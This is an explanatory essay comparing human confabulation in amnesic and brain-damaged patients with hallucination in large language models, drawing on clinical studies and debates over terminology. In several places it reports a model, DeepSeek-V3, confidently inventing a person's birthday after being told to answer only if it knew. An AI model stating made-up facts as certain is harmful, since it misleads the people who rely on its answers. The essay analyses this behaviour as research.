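# Human Confabulation as a Model for Language Model Hallucination

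## Confabulation in patients and hallucination in language models

Confabulation is a symptom of some brain injuries and diseases. A patient who confabulates makes false statements, often fluent and detailed, without intending to deceive or realizing that the statements are unfounded. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce fluent false statements. Engineers call these hallucinations, but since 2023 some psychiatrists, psychologists and journalists have argued that they more closely resemble confabulation.

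Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a patient, C, a 61-year-old man who admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day and whom a neighbour had found collapsed on the pavement. C had been in hospital for about ten weeks when an interviewer asked him how long he had been there. He said two days, and went on to talk about earlier "projects" and a job weighing chickens. He also said that his brother had emigrated and that they had been out of touch for years, although his brother was visiting him every week.

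In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in May 2025. They told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Like C's two days, the dates were specific and plausible, with no sign of doubt.

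In a much-quoted clinical definition, Berlyne in 1972 called confabulation a "falsification of memory occurring in clear consciousness in association with an organically derived amnesia"; *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) cites it at the start. "Clear consciousness" excludes delirium, and "organically derived" means that the memory loss has a physical cause in the brain. The definition is too narrow for much of what people now call confabulation, since some confabulators have no amnesia. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti prefers definitions based on whether a claim is ill-grounded, meaning that it did not come from a process that reliably tracks the truth. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) points out that someone with no access to the relevant evidence may still give a true answer by accident.

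Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether the output must be false. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, but they mention a common alternative under which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right autumn date, its output would be a hallucination only under the alternative definition. In the usual sense, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact with no sign of doubt. In clinical use, the word means perceiving something that is not there, such as a voice in an empty room.

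### Three neurological conditions

Writers who compare models with patients draw mostly on three conditions. One is Korsakoff syndrome, which C had. It results from a severe lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often after decades of heavy drinking, and typically shrinks the thalami and the mammillary bodies, small structures deep in the brain, and often the frontal lobes as well. Memory and learning suffer far more than other abilities. C's IQ was 90, compared with the 101 that Kopelman estimated for him before the illness, but his delayed recall of a short story was at the 1st percentile. Patients often place themselves in an earlier part of their lives. C, who entered hospital in the early 2000s, gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42.

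Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own impairment, caused by brain damage. In its best-known form, a stroke in the right hemisphere paralyses the left side of the body, and the patient maintains that nothing is wrong. When a doctor asks the patient to raise the paralysed arm, the patient may say that she has just raised it, or that it is a little tired today.

Split-brain surgery treats severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, so that seizures cannot spread between them. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, which after the operation has no direct access to visual information that reaches only the right hemisphere. If an experimenter flashes an instruction to walk so that only the right hemisphere receives it, the patient may stand up and, when asked why, say that he wanted to get a drink.

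These are quite different failures. C misremembers his past, the stroke patient is wrong about the present state of her body, and the split-brain patient is wrong about why he did something, though his memory may be intact. Someone who says that language models "confabulate" could therefore be comparing them to any of these patients, and evidence for one comparison does not necessarily support another.

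### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Clinicians have long divided confabulation in amnesia into two types. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* traces the division to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated confabulations "of embarrassment", which seem to cover a gap in memory, from others that go well beyond filling a gap and are often fantastic. In 1972, Berlyne likewise distinguished momentary confabulations, which draw on real autobiographical memories and occur only in reply to questions, from fantastic ones, which are grandiose and unprompted. Kopelman renamed the two types provoked and spontaneous in 1987, shifting the emphasis from how extravagant the story is to what triggers it. He also observed that provoked confabulations resemble the errors healthy people make when tested on material they learned long before.

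Researchers still dispute whether provoked and spontaneous confabulation are two disorders or two degrees of one. Schnider and colleagues tested sixteen patients with severe amnesia. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words each patient produced when recalling a word list; healthy people produce about one. Because an examiner can never be sure that they didn't prompt a story, the researchers classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had at some point acted on a confabulation. A man who announced that he was to address parliament did not qualify unless he did something about it, such as packing a suitcase. Six patients met the criterion. One of them, a 58-year-old woman, packed her case and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy needed feeding, although her children were adults. She produced no wrong words on the list. Another patient,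 a 42-year-old woman, produced 37 but never confabulated in conversation.

Those two women are hard to place on a single scale of severity. But sixteen patients is a small group, and Psychiatric Times reports a later imaging study that linked provoked confabulation to damage in the inferior medial frontal lobe, close to the area other researchers had linked to spontaneous confabulation.

Armin Schnider, the neurologist who led the 1996 study, has since proposed four forms in place of two. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, set them out with cases:

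- Intrusions are false items in a memory test, such as words that were never on the list.
- Momentary confabulations are false recollections that a patient voices in reply to a question, or in another situation that invites a comment.
- Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations are ones that a disoriented patient acts on. One man believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, both of whom regularly visited him in hospital.
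- Fantastic confabulations are nonsensical or wildly implausible. A 34-year-old man with brain damage from a cardiac arrest related that soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden the day before to kill him, because he was a spy.

In the older vocabulary, intrusions and momentary confabulations are both "provoked" confabulations. A chatbot's errors also appear to be provoked, since it generates text in response to a prompt. The patients clinicians find most striking, who walk out of the hospital to catch an imaginary taxi, are a less obvious model for these errors.

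### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) explains that the transformer, the design behind current chatbots, uses a mechanism called self-attention to represent each token based on the tokens around it, weighing their importance. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question about a birthday can produce three different dates when asked three times. The answer "I don't know" is also made of tokens, so it appears only if the model gives them enough probability. This basic loop has no separate step for checking a finished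 date against a record of birthdays, although developers can add a search engine or another checking tool.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast collection of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting base model approximates the distribution of language in that collection, meaning which tokens tend to follow which. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge alternative answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer they preferred more probable. Developers often use post-training to reduce hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several post-training methods do so.

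### How the word crossed over

Engineers were using "hallucination" well before chatbots became popular. By 2017, researchers at Google were applying it to machine translations that bore no relation to the source text, and the press began using it after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In an April 2023 article for Ars Technica, the journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" instead. Willison (2023), a programmer who had helped to review the article, recommended the article on his blog as an account of the "hallucination/confabulation problem". In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, published the same month, Willison used both words side by side and argued that warning the public mattered more than choosing between them.

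Others thought the choice of term did matter. Benning argued in *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (August 2023) that a chatbot's falsehoods do not come from misperceiving the user's prompt, so "hallucination", a word for false perception, misdescribes them. On this view, "confabulation" fits because clinicians already use it for ill-grounded memories, and a model generates text from statistical relations among words, without a store of remembered facts or events.

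Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) make the most developed early case for the term "confabulation" in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, published in PLOS Digital Health that November. Their main argument is that a clinical hallucination is a sensory experience, which language models do not have, so "hallucination" suggests a consciousness for which there is no evidence. They describe confabulation as a mistaken reconstruction that draws on existing knowledge, expectation and context, and they think this fairly describes a model that builds answers from learned patterns. They add that the word has the advantage of implying no subjective experience. Their definition of confabulation as the production of "a false memory that is not intended to deceive" weakens this claim. It is unclear whether a model has memories, or whether "not intended" means anything for a system that may have no intentions.

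Smith and colleagues also argue from anatomy. They write that confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, which leaves the more literal and overoptimistic left hemisphere in control. They liken a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, and human supervision to the missing right one. The analogy fits anosognosia after a right-sided stroke reasonably well, but it fits amnesic confabulation poorly. The focal damage behind the behaviourally spontaneous form involves the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, or structures directly connected with it. Nahum and colleagues studied ten patients with that form, and three had damage to the left orbitofrontal cortex.

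Researchers still disagree about the terms. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal NEJM AI, argues again that "hallucination" puts the error in the wrong domain, and proposes separating ordinary from delusional confabulation in models. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a perspective article from 2026, keeps both words, calling the errors of chatbots confabulations and those of speech-recognition systems functional hallucinations. In psychiatry, a functional hallucination is one that a real stimulus triggers, such as a voice heard in running water. Computer scientists have given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), it means a wrong answer that varies with irrelevant details, while in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), it means a wrong answer that persists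 however the model is run.

### What the comparison claims

The clinical word "confabulation" is attractive because it names a kind of error that is neither a lie nor an ordinary mistake. A liar knows that the statement is false or unfounded. Someone who misreads a calendar makes an ordinary mistake; they had evidence, slipped in using a normally reliable method, and can correct the error by looking again. C's two days fit neither description, and neither do the answers of Henry, a patient with frontal damage whom Bortolotti discusses. Henry said that he had been married for four months, when it was thirty years. When asked how he could then have four children, he said that they were adopted, which was also false. Bortolotti calls the second answer a secondary confabulation, a further false statement in defence of the first, and takes both to be sincere.

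How staff classify a patient's false stories has practical consequences in a hospital or nursing home. Psychiatric Times describes Mr A, a 73-year-old stroke patient whose care aides took his false stories about them as malicious and called him a liar. False statements by chatbots are also hard to name. "Lie" implies that the model knows the statement is false, and "mistake" implies that a usually reliable procedure failed. "Confabulation" seems to avoid both implications, but it can refer to three different claims, each of which depends on a different kind of evidence.

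The most modest claim is that patients and models produce similar falsehoods in similar circumstances, with similar fluency, and respond similarly when challenged. Researchers can check this by observing behaviour, without examining the brain or the network's internals. Most of the argument for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" requires only this claim.

A bolder claim is that the mechanism is the same. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) calls the parallel between Korsakoff confabulation and hallucination formal, not metaphorical, on the ground that both systems only run forward and neither can review its own output. The argument rests on a table of matching descriptions, at least one of which is doubtful. The table gives damage to the hippocampus as the root cause in patients, whereas Kopelman lists damage to the thalami, the mammillary bodies and often the frontal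 lobes. More generally, Nahum and colleagues concluded that momentary confabulations probably have several different causes among patients. If so, similar behaviour is poor evidence that a brain and a transformer share a mechanism, since it does not guarantee a shared mechanism even between two human brains.

The remaining claim is about trust and blame. C's statements about where he is shouldn't be relied on, but he shouldn't be blamed for them. Saying that a model confabulates often suggests that its falsehoods should be treated the same way, as claims that need checking but aren't deceitful. The model's behaviour alone may justify the distrust. Excusing the model is harder to justify, because C is innocent only if he believes what he says. Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality*, describes such stories as the patient's honest account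 of reality as he perceives it. One of his patients, in hospital in Berne, conceded that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux but insisted that he was in Bordeaux. A model could reproduce that exchange word for word without having any belief to report honestly, and the company that trained it would still be responsible for the result.

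## What patients with amnesia make up, and when they say they do not know

The most familiar explanation of confabulation is that patients fill gaps in their memory. A man who cannot remember yesterday makes something up and believes it because he has no real memory to compare it with. Bortolotti describes Henry as filling the gaps in what he knows of his past with guesses that are plausible to him. The American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual described confabulation as reciting imaginary events to fill gaps in memory. In an older version of this explanation, from 1932, Van der Horst held that patients confabulate out of embarrassment. This implies that they sense their memory failing, though he did not say whether they cover it up knowingly.

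If patients filled gaps in memory indiscriminately, they should answer even questions about things they cannot possibly know, but most do not. The gap-filling explanation is easy to apply to language models, because a model asked for a fact it lacks generates a plausible one. If patients did the same, "confabulation" would be a good name for the model's error.

### Questions about things that do not exist

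Mercer and colleagues came close to a test in 1977. They asked patients very hard questions and noted which ones drew "I don't know". In a second session they repeated those questions, falsely telling patients that they had answered last time but the examiner had forgotten to write the answer down. Patients who confabulated more were no more likely to produce an answer than those who confabulated less. But Mercer's team had to assume that patients who said "I don't know" really did not know, and the false remark pushed patients to invent something.

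Schnider and colleagues avoided both problems in their 1996 study of sixteen amnesic patients by asking about things that do not exist. Fifteen of their thirty questions concerned real people, places and fairly rare words, such as "Who is Prince Charles?" and "What is a gazelle?" The other fifteen concerned invented ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?" The examiner told the patients only to answer as well as they could. Fifteen of the sixteen patients took the test, including five of the six spontaneous confabulators (the patients who had acted on their false stories). Twelve healthy people of similar age and education also took it.

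| Group | People tested | Mean number of invented items answered (out of 15) | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0–3 |
| Spontaneous confabulators | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 0–8 |
| Other amnesic patients | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.50). Nine of the fifteen patients answered none of the invented questions, including two spontaneous confabulators. Provoked confabulation, counted as wrong words in word-list recall, was also only weakly correlated with the number of invented questions a patient answered (correlation 0.16).

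The mean for spontaneous confabulators is still four times the healthy mean, and nearly all of the excess comes from two people. The published figures are consistent only if one patient answered eight questions, another answered seven, and the other three answered one in total. The groups are too small for the lack of a significant difference to rule out that a minority of confabulators will answer almost anything, but the tendency isn't common to all of them.

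In the 2012 study that compared four forms of confabulation, Nahum and colleagues in Schnider's group gave the same questionnaire to 25 amnesic patients, and 20 answered none of the invented questions. Fifteen of the 25 also took a separate questionnaire about their own lives, their surroundings and general knowledge, on which healthy people normally produce no confabulations. All 15 confabulated on it at least once, including 11 who had answered none of the invented questions. These 11 made false statements about things they should have known, but said "I don't know" when asked about Princess Lolita.

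The same study contains the best evidence on the other side. Patients who confabulated more on the general questionnaire also answered more invented questions, with a correlation of 0.69. But much of this correlation depends on the man who said that soldiers had landed in his garden to kill him. He had the highest score on both tests, with 21 confabulations and five invented questions answered. Among the other fourteen patients, the correlation is only about 0.30, which could easily be chance in so small a group.

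In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, a review of his group's research, Schnider (2013) accepts that gap-filling appears to explain some of the false answers patients give in conversation, but he finds no link between it and the confabulations patients act on. He also thinks gap-filling might explain what a false idea is about, or why a patient talks about it, even when something else explains why the patient believes it. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) say in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* that the gap-filling account has been disconfirmed.

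That conclusion seems too strong, because the invented questions test only one version of the account. Schnider and colleagues assumed that a patient who fills gaps would fill any gap. But never having heard of Premont is no embarrassment, so a patient has less reason to hide it than to hide that he can't say what he did this morning. One of their patients, a 53-year-old woman, fits the older idea fairly well. She played down any mention of her bad memory and made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. When asked about her plans for the day, she invented unrealistic activities, and the staff could never tell whether she believed in them.

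Embarrassment is a poor explanation for other patients' confabulations. The woman who packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy did not know that her memory had failed, so she had no reason to cover it up.

### Whether there is a gap to fill

The gap-filling account also assumes that the memory is missing. Schnider and colleagues checked this by testing whether their patients could store new information. They showed each patient a series of 120 pictures, in which eight pictures recurred and the rest appeared once. The patient had to say whether each picture had already appeared. About twenty other pictures separated one appearance from the next, too many for the patient to rely on short-term memory. Two other versions of the test used meaningless designs and made-up words.

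Spontaneous confabulators did about as well as the other amnesic patients on all three versions, and some scored in the normal range. Scores on these tests also did not predict how many wrong words a patient produced when recalling a list. A patient can therefore confabulate while storing new information normally. Schnider and colleagues concluded that spontaneous confabulators mix up memories from different occasions, which would explain why they don't feel that anything is missing.

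The provoked kind needs a different explanation, since some patients had a problem with only one of the two kinds. The spontaneous confabulators produced no more wrong words on average than the other patients (P = 0.9), and two of the six were within the normal range. Three of the five patients with the most wrong words had never acted on a confabulation. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and usually take it as evidence that two problems have separate causes. Nahum and colleagues found the same pattern sixteen years later.

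Patients who recalled more correct words from the list after a delay also produced more wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.76, though none of the sixteen patients could recall more than four correct words. The number of wrong words also correlated with the number of correct words on the last of five learning trials (0.50) and with the number of words a patient could produce in a verbal fluency test unrelated to the list (0.51).

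Schnider and colleagues point out that a good memory can't itself be the cause, because healthy people would then make the most errors. They suggest instead that recalling a list and producing words on demand both require an active search, and that a patient who searches widely through a damaged memory finds more right words and more wrong ones. For example, the 42-year-old woman with 37 wrong words recalled eleven correct words on the last learning trial, more than any other patient. Most of her errors were items from other tests, some of which she had taken days before. The woman with the suitcase, who produced no wrong words, recalled five correct words on that trial and none after the delay.

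On this reading, provoked confabulation is a side effect of trying hard to remember. Schnider and colleagues add that some patients confabulated only in their first memory tests and others began only after several months, which looks more like a strategy for coping with a poor memory than a fixed symptom. The statistical support for this reading has not held up, though. Nahum and colleagues counted the wrong words produced by 27 patients and found correlations of only 0.09 with delayed recall and 0.08 with verbal fluency. No other measure predicted the errors either.

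### The Confabulation Battery

Questions about invented people show when patients abstain, but reveal little about what patients make up. To study that, researchers often use the Confabulation Battery, which Gianfranco Dalla Barba first published in 1993. It has 165 questions, fifteen in each of eleven domains. Four domains cover the patient's own life: personal facts such as age and address, particular past events, orientation in time and place, and plans for the future. Five cover impersonal knowledge: the meanings of words, recent news, famous events between 1940 and 1990, history before 1900, and what is likely to happen in the world over the next ten years.

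The remaining two domains consist of thirty questions that a healthy person should be unable to answer, so the correct response is "I don't know". Some are about general knowledge, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living. Others are about the patient's own past, such as "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?" Unlike the questions about Princess Lolita, many of these have a true answer, but almost no one knows it.

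Examiners score each reply as correct, wrong, "I don't know" or a confabulation. The boundary between a wrong answer and a confabulation is partly conventional. For the current year, an error of more than five years counts as a confabulation, so C's answer of 1976, given in the early 2000s, would count. For most other questions, raters judge whether the answer differs greatly from the truth. Questions about the future have no correct answer, but a reply can still contradict the patient's situation. One man, in hospital and in a wheelchair, said he would be going to work the next day. Dalla Barba (2018) argues in *The confabulation battery* that researchers can hardly draw conclusions about the causes of confabulation if they don't report how much their patients confabulate and in which domains.

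In *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016) gave the battery to thirteen patients twice, on average about a year apart. The patients had various kinds of brain damage, including strokes, head injuries and one case of Korsakoff syndrome. All were severe confabulators, meaning they confabulated on at least 40% of the questions about particular past events. Thirteen healthy people confabulated only sporadically. The patients produced 471 confabulations in the first session and 396 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

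Even in the first session, confabulations made up only about 22% of the answers from a group the researchers had chosen for its severity. Patients confabulated most often on questions about particular past events. They generally confabulated more about their own past, present and future than about impersonal matters.

The two sets of unanswerable questions, for which the correct answer was "I don't know", were among those the patients handled best. Questions about personal facts drew more correct answers than any other kind except these two. Patients still confabulated on some unanswerable questions, and did so significantly more often on both sets than when defining words. Nahum and colleagues used an earlier version of Dalla Barba's questions and found so few confabulations on the unanswerable items that they did not analyse them separately.

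### Where the false content comes from

Dalla Barba and colleagues had three raters sort the confabulations by content. In the first session, 37% were habits, meaning the patient mistook something he had done many times for a single event, or gave a well-known public event in place of the one in question. Another 19% were true episodes that the patient had put in the wrong time or place. Confusions with a related event or between family members made up 18%, and plausible inventions with no recognizable source another 18%. The proportions were almost the same a year later. Bizarre confabulations made up less than 2%.

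In a typical habit confabulation, a hospital patient who is asked what he did yesterday says he went to work and had dinner at home "as usual". Before his illness, that would usually have been a good guess. C told his interviewer that he had taken his girlfriend to his parents' house at Christmas and that he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster. Kopelman notes that both statements had once been true. Schnider's patients also acted mostly on ideas that came from real experience. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a brain haemorrhage, kept leaving her therapy sessions because she was convinced she had patients to see.

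A 2014 experiment by Serra and colleagues supports the idea that confabulators mistake routines for single events. They gave confabulating and non-confabulating amnesic patients a recognition test in which some items had appeared once and others four times. The confabulators, unlike the other amnesic patients, tended to judge that the repeated items had appeared only once. Patients who made this error more often also produced more habit confabulations on the battery. The Paris Brain Institute's *Confabulators* (2014) describes the result as memories of routine events replacing memories of single ones.

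These confabulations are so ordinary that a listener who doesn't know the patient usually can't detect them. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a man, MG, who told a radiologist, while waiting for a brain scan, that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted to neurology. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

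There is no evidence that MG had ever accompanied a friend to such a department, so his story is hard to explain as a misplaced habit. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no routine fits, the patient may settle on whatever would best explain his situation. This comes close to the gap-filling account that they reject, except that they do not suggest the patient is embarrassed. If they are right, gap-filling may describe part of the 18% to 20% of confabulations that have no recognizable source.

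Other researchers emphasize the role of wishes in confabulation. Some confabulations describe a better situation than the patient's real one, and several studies have reported that the content is often pleasant. Dalla Barba and La Corte accept this but point out that patients also produce dark stories. One of the men in the 2012 study believed that his wife and daughter had died.

Confabulations are also fairly stable. Patients who confabulated in answer to a question in the first session did so again a year later 44.7% of the time, and 72.9% of those repeat confabulations were of the same type as the first. If the two types were independent, only about a quarter would match. CA, an earlier patient of Dalla Barba's with Korsakoff syndrome, was more consistent. She confabulated again on 91% of the questions she had confabulated on before, and 78% of those repeat confabulations were of the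 same type. These figures compare only the type of content, so a patient who said first that he had gone to work and later that he had dined at home would count as consistent.

### Patients who answer the unanswerable questions

A few patients do what the gap-filling account predicts. Dalla Barba (2009), in *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?*, describes LM, a man with Korsakoff syndrome who consistently confabulated when asked questions about his past that healthy people and other confabulators usually answer with "I don't know". According to a Medical Xpress news item with the same title, LM, who was 68 and had been drinking heavily for more than thirty years, said that he had spent 13 March 1985 in the Senart Forest and that he had been wearing shorts and a T-shirt on the first day of summer in 1979.

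Dalla Barba called this "confabulatory hypermnesia" (hypermnesia is an abnormally full memory), and according to the news item it was the first reported case. An MRI scan showed nothing remarkable, and no more basic cognitive problem explained LM's answers. Their content was still typical of confabulation, since LM had often gone to the Senart Forest with his family. He differed from other patients mainly in which questions he was willing to answer.

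Kopelman's patients are less clear exceptions. On the unanswerable questions about their own past, C had a confabulation score of 5, and AB, a woman with Korsakoff syndrome who was also found to have cancer, scored 7.5. Two healthy people averaged 2.0. But a patient with frontal damage whom Kopelman classes as non-confabulating also scored 5, so the raised scores may not be specific to confabulation. On the unanswerable questions about general knowledge, C and AB scored 1 and 1.3, below the healthy average of 2.0. C did say that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur, but he rarely made up such facts. Asked about his own past, he said that he had been working the previous year as an aircraft technician, a job he had held thirty years earlier.

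### What this means for the comparison with models

In the standard example of a hallucination, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday. Most people don't know this, just as they don't know the occupation of Marilyn Monroe's father. Most amnesic patients, even severe confabulators, would probably have said that they didn't know. The model gave a date every time, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. In this respect it resembles LM, whose confabulation Dalla Barba thought unusual enough to need a new name. C and AB, by contrast, seldom confabulated on unanswerable questions about general knowledge.

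Patients and language models are more alike in the content of their errors. Dalla Barba and colleagues write that confabulators tend to give answers that would very probably be true in the situation they are asked about. A language model also generates what is probable given the text so far, which makes its mistakes plausible. But patients draw their probable answers mostly from their own routines, and they confabulate most about their own lives. A model has no personal past, so it cannot report a typical day in place of what happened yesterday. The false birthdays it gives are errors of impersonal knowledge, where patients confabulate less.

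Saying "I don't know" does not show that a patient has a reliable sense of what he knows. He can give that answer to the question about 13 March 1985 without searching his memory, because he knows that people don't remember dates like that. The same patient may then describe a dinner at home last night that never happened. He seems to have kept a sense of what people in general can be expected to know, but lost track of what he himself has forgotten. A model could, in principle, learn to decline questions that almost nobody can answer and still state falsehoods about things it might be expected to know. DeepSeek-V3 did not decline even when asked for a stranger's birthday.

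## Why patients do not notice that a memory is false

A hospital patient who says he had dinner at home last night has forgotten the real evening. Forgetting it does not explain why he believes his own account, because many people with severe amnesia try to remember and know that they can't.

Two papers from 2026 describe such people. *Memory and Resting‐State Connectivity in Acute Transient Global Amnesia* reports on patients during a sudden memory loss that usually passes within a day. They had profound difficulty recalling or recognizing anything new, but their judgement of their own memory (metamemory) was accurate for individual answers. The researchers trace the amnesia to a brief fault in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to store new memories, and its neighbouring regions. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* describes three severely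 amnesic people at Toulouse University Hospital who were openly puzzled by the breaks in their experience. One said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today."

Confabulating patients seem to lack this puzzlement, so most researchers look for a second fault alongside the amnesia. Psychiatric Times describes a "dual-lesion" hypothesis that confabulation requires both amnesia and frontal lobe damage. Frontal damage should also impair executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks. But Schnider's group has repeatedly reported that patients who act on their confabulations do no worse on executive tests than equally amnesic patients who don't.

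The group's 2012 results are less clear-cut. In one test, patients connected numbers in order, then alternated between numbers and letters. Nahum and colleagues found that alternating slowed the patients who acted on their confabulations significantly more than the others. Across the 19 patients who answered a questionnaire about their lives and general knowledge, this slowing accounted for 70% of the variation in the number of confabulations. Some of that association may come from the man who described soldiers landing in his garden, since he confabulated most and took 405 seconds to complete the alternating task. Even so, poor mental flexibility seems to be one cause of the false answers patients give to questions.

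The term "frontal damage" also specifies only where the injury is. Rival accounts of confabulation differ on what the tissue did before it was damaged, and according to one, it did no checking.

### Searching memory and checking what comes back

Morris Moscovitch, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, developed an account called strategic retrieval to explain how people recall memories. A question like "What is your name?" brings an answer to mind directly, but other questions require a search. A man who wants to know what he did last Tuesday might think of where he usually is on Tuesdays and wait for something more specific to come to mind. Several memories may come back, including some from other Tuesdays.

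In the account that Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues published in 2006, a healthy person uses two checks to reject false memories. The first is a feeling of rightness, a fast, intuitive sense that a memory fits what the person was looking for. The second is slower and deliberate. The person compares the memory with other things he knows, such as that he has been in hospital since Sunday. Everyone has faulty memories, and confabulation occurs when these checks fail to reject one. The fast check probably matters more for the patient's conviction, because someone who had lost only the slow one might still sense that something was wrong.

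The patient experiments behind this account tested for errors about things outside the patient's own life. In 1997 Moscovitch and Melo gave patients cue words and asked for a personal experience or a historical event connected with each. Confabulating patients gave more wrong details than other patients. Gilboa's team had patients retell fairy tales and Bible stories, and the confabulating patients again got more details wrong. A fairy tale is not an event from the patient's life, so a patient who gets one wrong cannot be mixing up when personal events happened. Moscovitch had already included mistakes about history, geography and fairy tales in a 1995 list of the features of confabulation.

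These results are hard to explain if confabulation is purely a confusion about time. But Nahum and colleagues found that patients who acted on their confabulations gave more false answers than other amnesic patients to questions about personal events and orientation (8.7 against 4.5 on average), while the difference on general knowledge was small and not significant (1.3 against 0.5). The two findings may be compatible, because answering a short factual question takes little searching, whereas retelling a story requires finding one detail after another and discarding those that belong elsewhere.

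In a related theory, Marcia Johnson and colleagues attribute confabulation to a fault in source monitoring, the process of working out whether a memory comes from a real event or from imagination. Johnson's team tested this in 1997 and found that a confabulating patient did no worse on source-monitoring tasks than patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. Poor source monitoring therefore can't be enough on its own to cause confabulation.

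Recent work has concentrated on what a feeling of rightness might consist of. One candidate is a comparison with a schema, a general outline of how events of some kind usually go. In *Contextual Modulation of Semantic Coherence in vmPFC Patients' Mental Constructions*, Stendardi, Reale and colleagues (2026) studied eight patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes that overlaps with the area Schnider studies. The researchers showed them a series of objects, such as a swing or a fishing rod, and asked them to imagine a scene around each one and an event that might happen there. They then measured how close in meaning each sentence was to the next. The patients' stories were less coherent than those of healthy people (0.35 against 0.41 on a similarity scale) and stayed closer to the object shown.

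When the prompt was a whole sentence, the patients' stories were at least as coherent as anyone else's. Stendardi and colleagues conclude that schemas survive this kind of damage in a degraded, simplified form, and that patients have trouble activating them from a slight cue. If the feeling of rightness depends on schemas, a patient with only a crude outline of "an evening in hospital" would have little to compare a false memory with. This remains a conjecture, because the task measured imagination and did not require patients to tell true memories from false ones.

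### A filter for the present

In Schnider's account, the failed check is much narrower. This check, which Schnider calls reality filtering, detects only whether a memory concerns the present, not where the memory came from or whether its details are right.

The main evidence comes from running the picture-recognition test of the 1996 study twice, with the same drawings in a different order the second time. In each run, the patient should say "yes" only to drawings that have already appeared in that run. A shortened version might go like this:

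| Run | Drawing | Correct answer | Typical answer of a patient who acts on confabulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ship | no | no |
| 1 | key | no | no |
| 1 | ship | yes | yes |
| 1 | pear | no | no |
| 2 | pear | no | yes |
| 2 | ship | no | yes |
| 2 | key | no | no |
| 2 | pear | yes | yes |

In the first run, familiarity is enough, because if the ship looks familiar, it has appeared before. In the second run everything looks familiar, and the patient has to sense whether the familiarity comes from the current run or the earlier one. Healthy people find this easy. Patients who act on their confabulations say "yes" the first time a drawing such as the pear appears in the second run, because they accurately remember it from the first.

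Nahum and colleagues scored the task by dividing false "yes" answers by correct ones in each run, then subtracting the first run's result from the second's. Suppose a patient recognizes 30 of the 40 repeated drawings in both runs, and wrongly says "yes" to 3 first appearances in run one and 18 in run two. The score is 18/30 − 3/30, or 0.5. Because of the subtraction, a patient who says "yes" too freely in both runs will score close to zero. In Schnider's early studies, healthy people and non-confabulating patients scored below 0.3, and spontaneous confabulators scored 0.3 or higher. In 2012, the average score was 0.52 for patients who acted on their confabulations and 0.18 for the other amnesic patients.

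Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* summarizes a 1999 study in which Schnider and Ptak compared six spontaneous confabulators with twelve equally amnesic patients and ten healthy people. It concluded that the confabulators may be activating too many memories rather than too few. Schnider also reports that as individual patients regained the ability to do the second run, they stopped confabulating, stopped acting on false ideas and became oriented again.

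Timing may explain why patients don't notice that a memory is false. In healthy people, scalp electrodes record different responses to new and repeated drawings about 400 to 600 milliseconds after they appear, which Schnider takes to be the stage of recognition. The response to a drawing's first appearance in the second run, which is where patients make mistakes, differs earlier. At 200 to 300 milliseconds, it lacks the negative voltage over the front of the head that every other item produces. Schnider infers that the brain sorts a memory as current or not current before the person recognizes what it is about. If the sorting fails, the memory reaches awareness indistinguishable from a thought about the present, so the patient can't notice the error.

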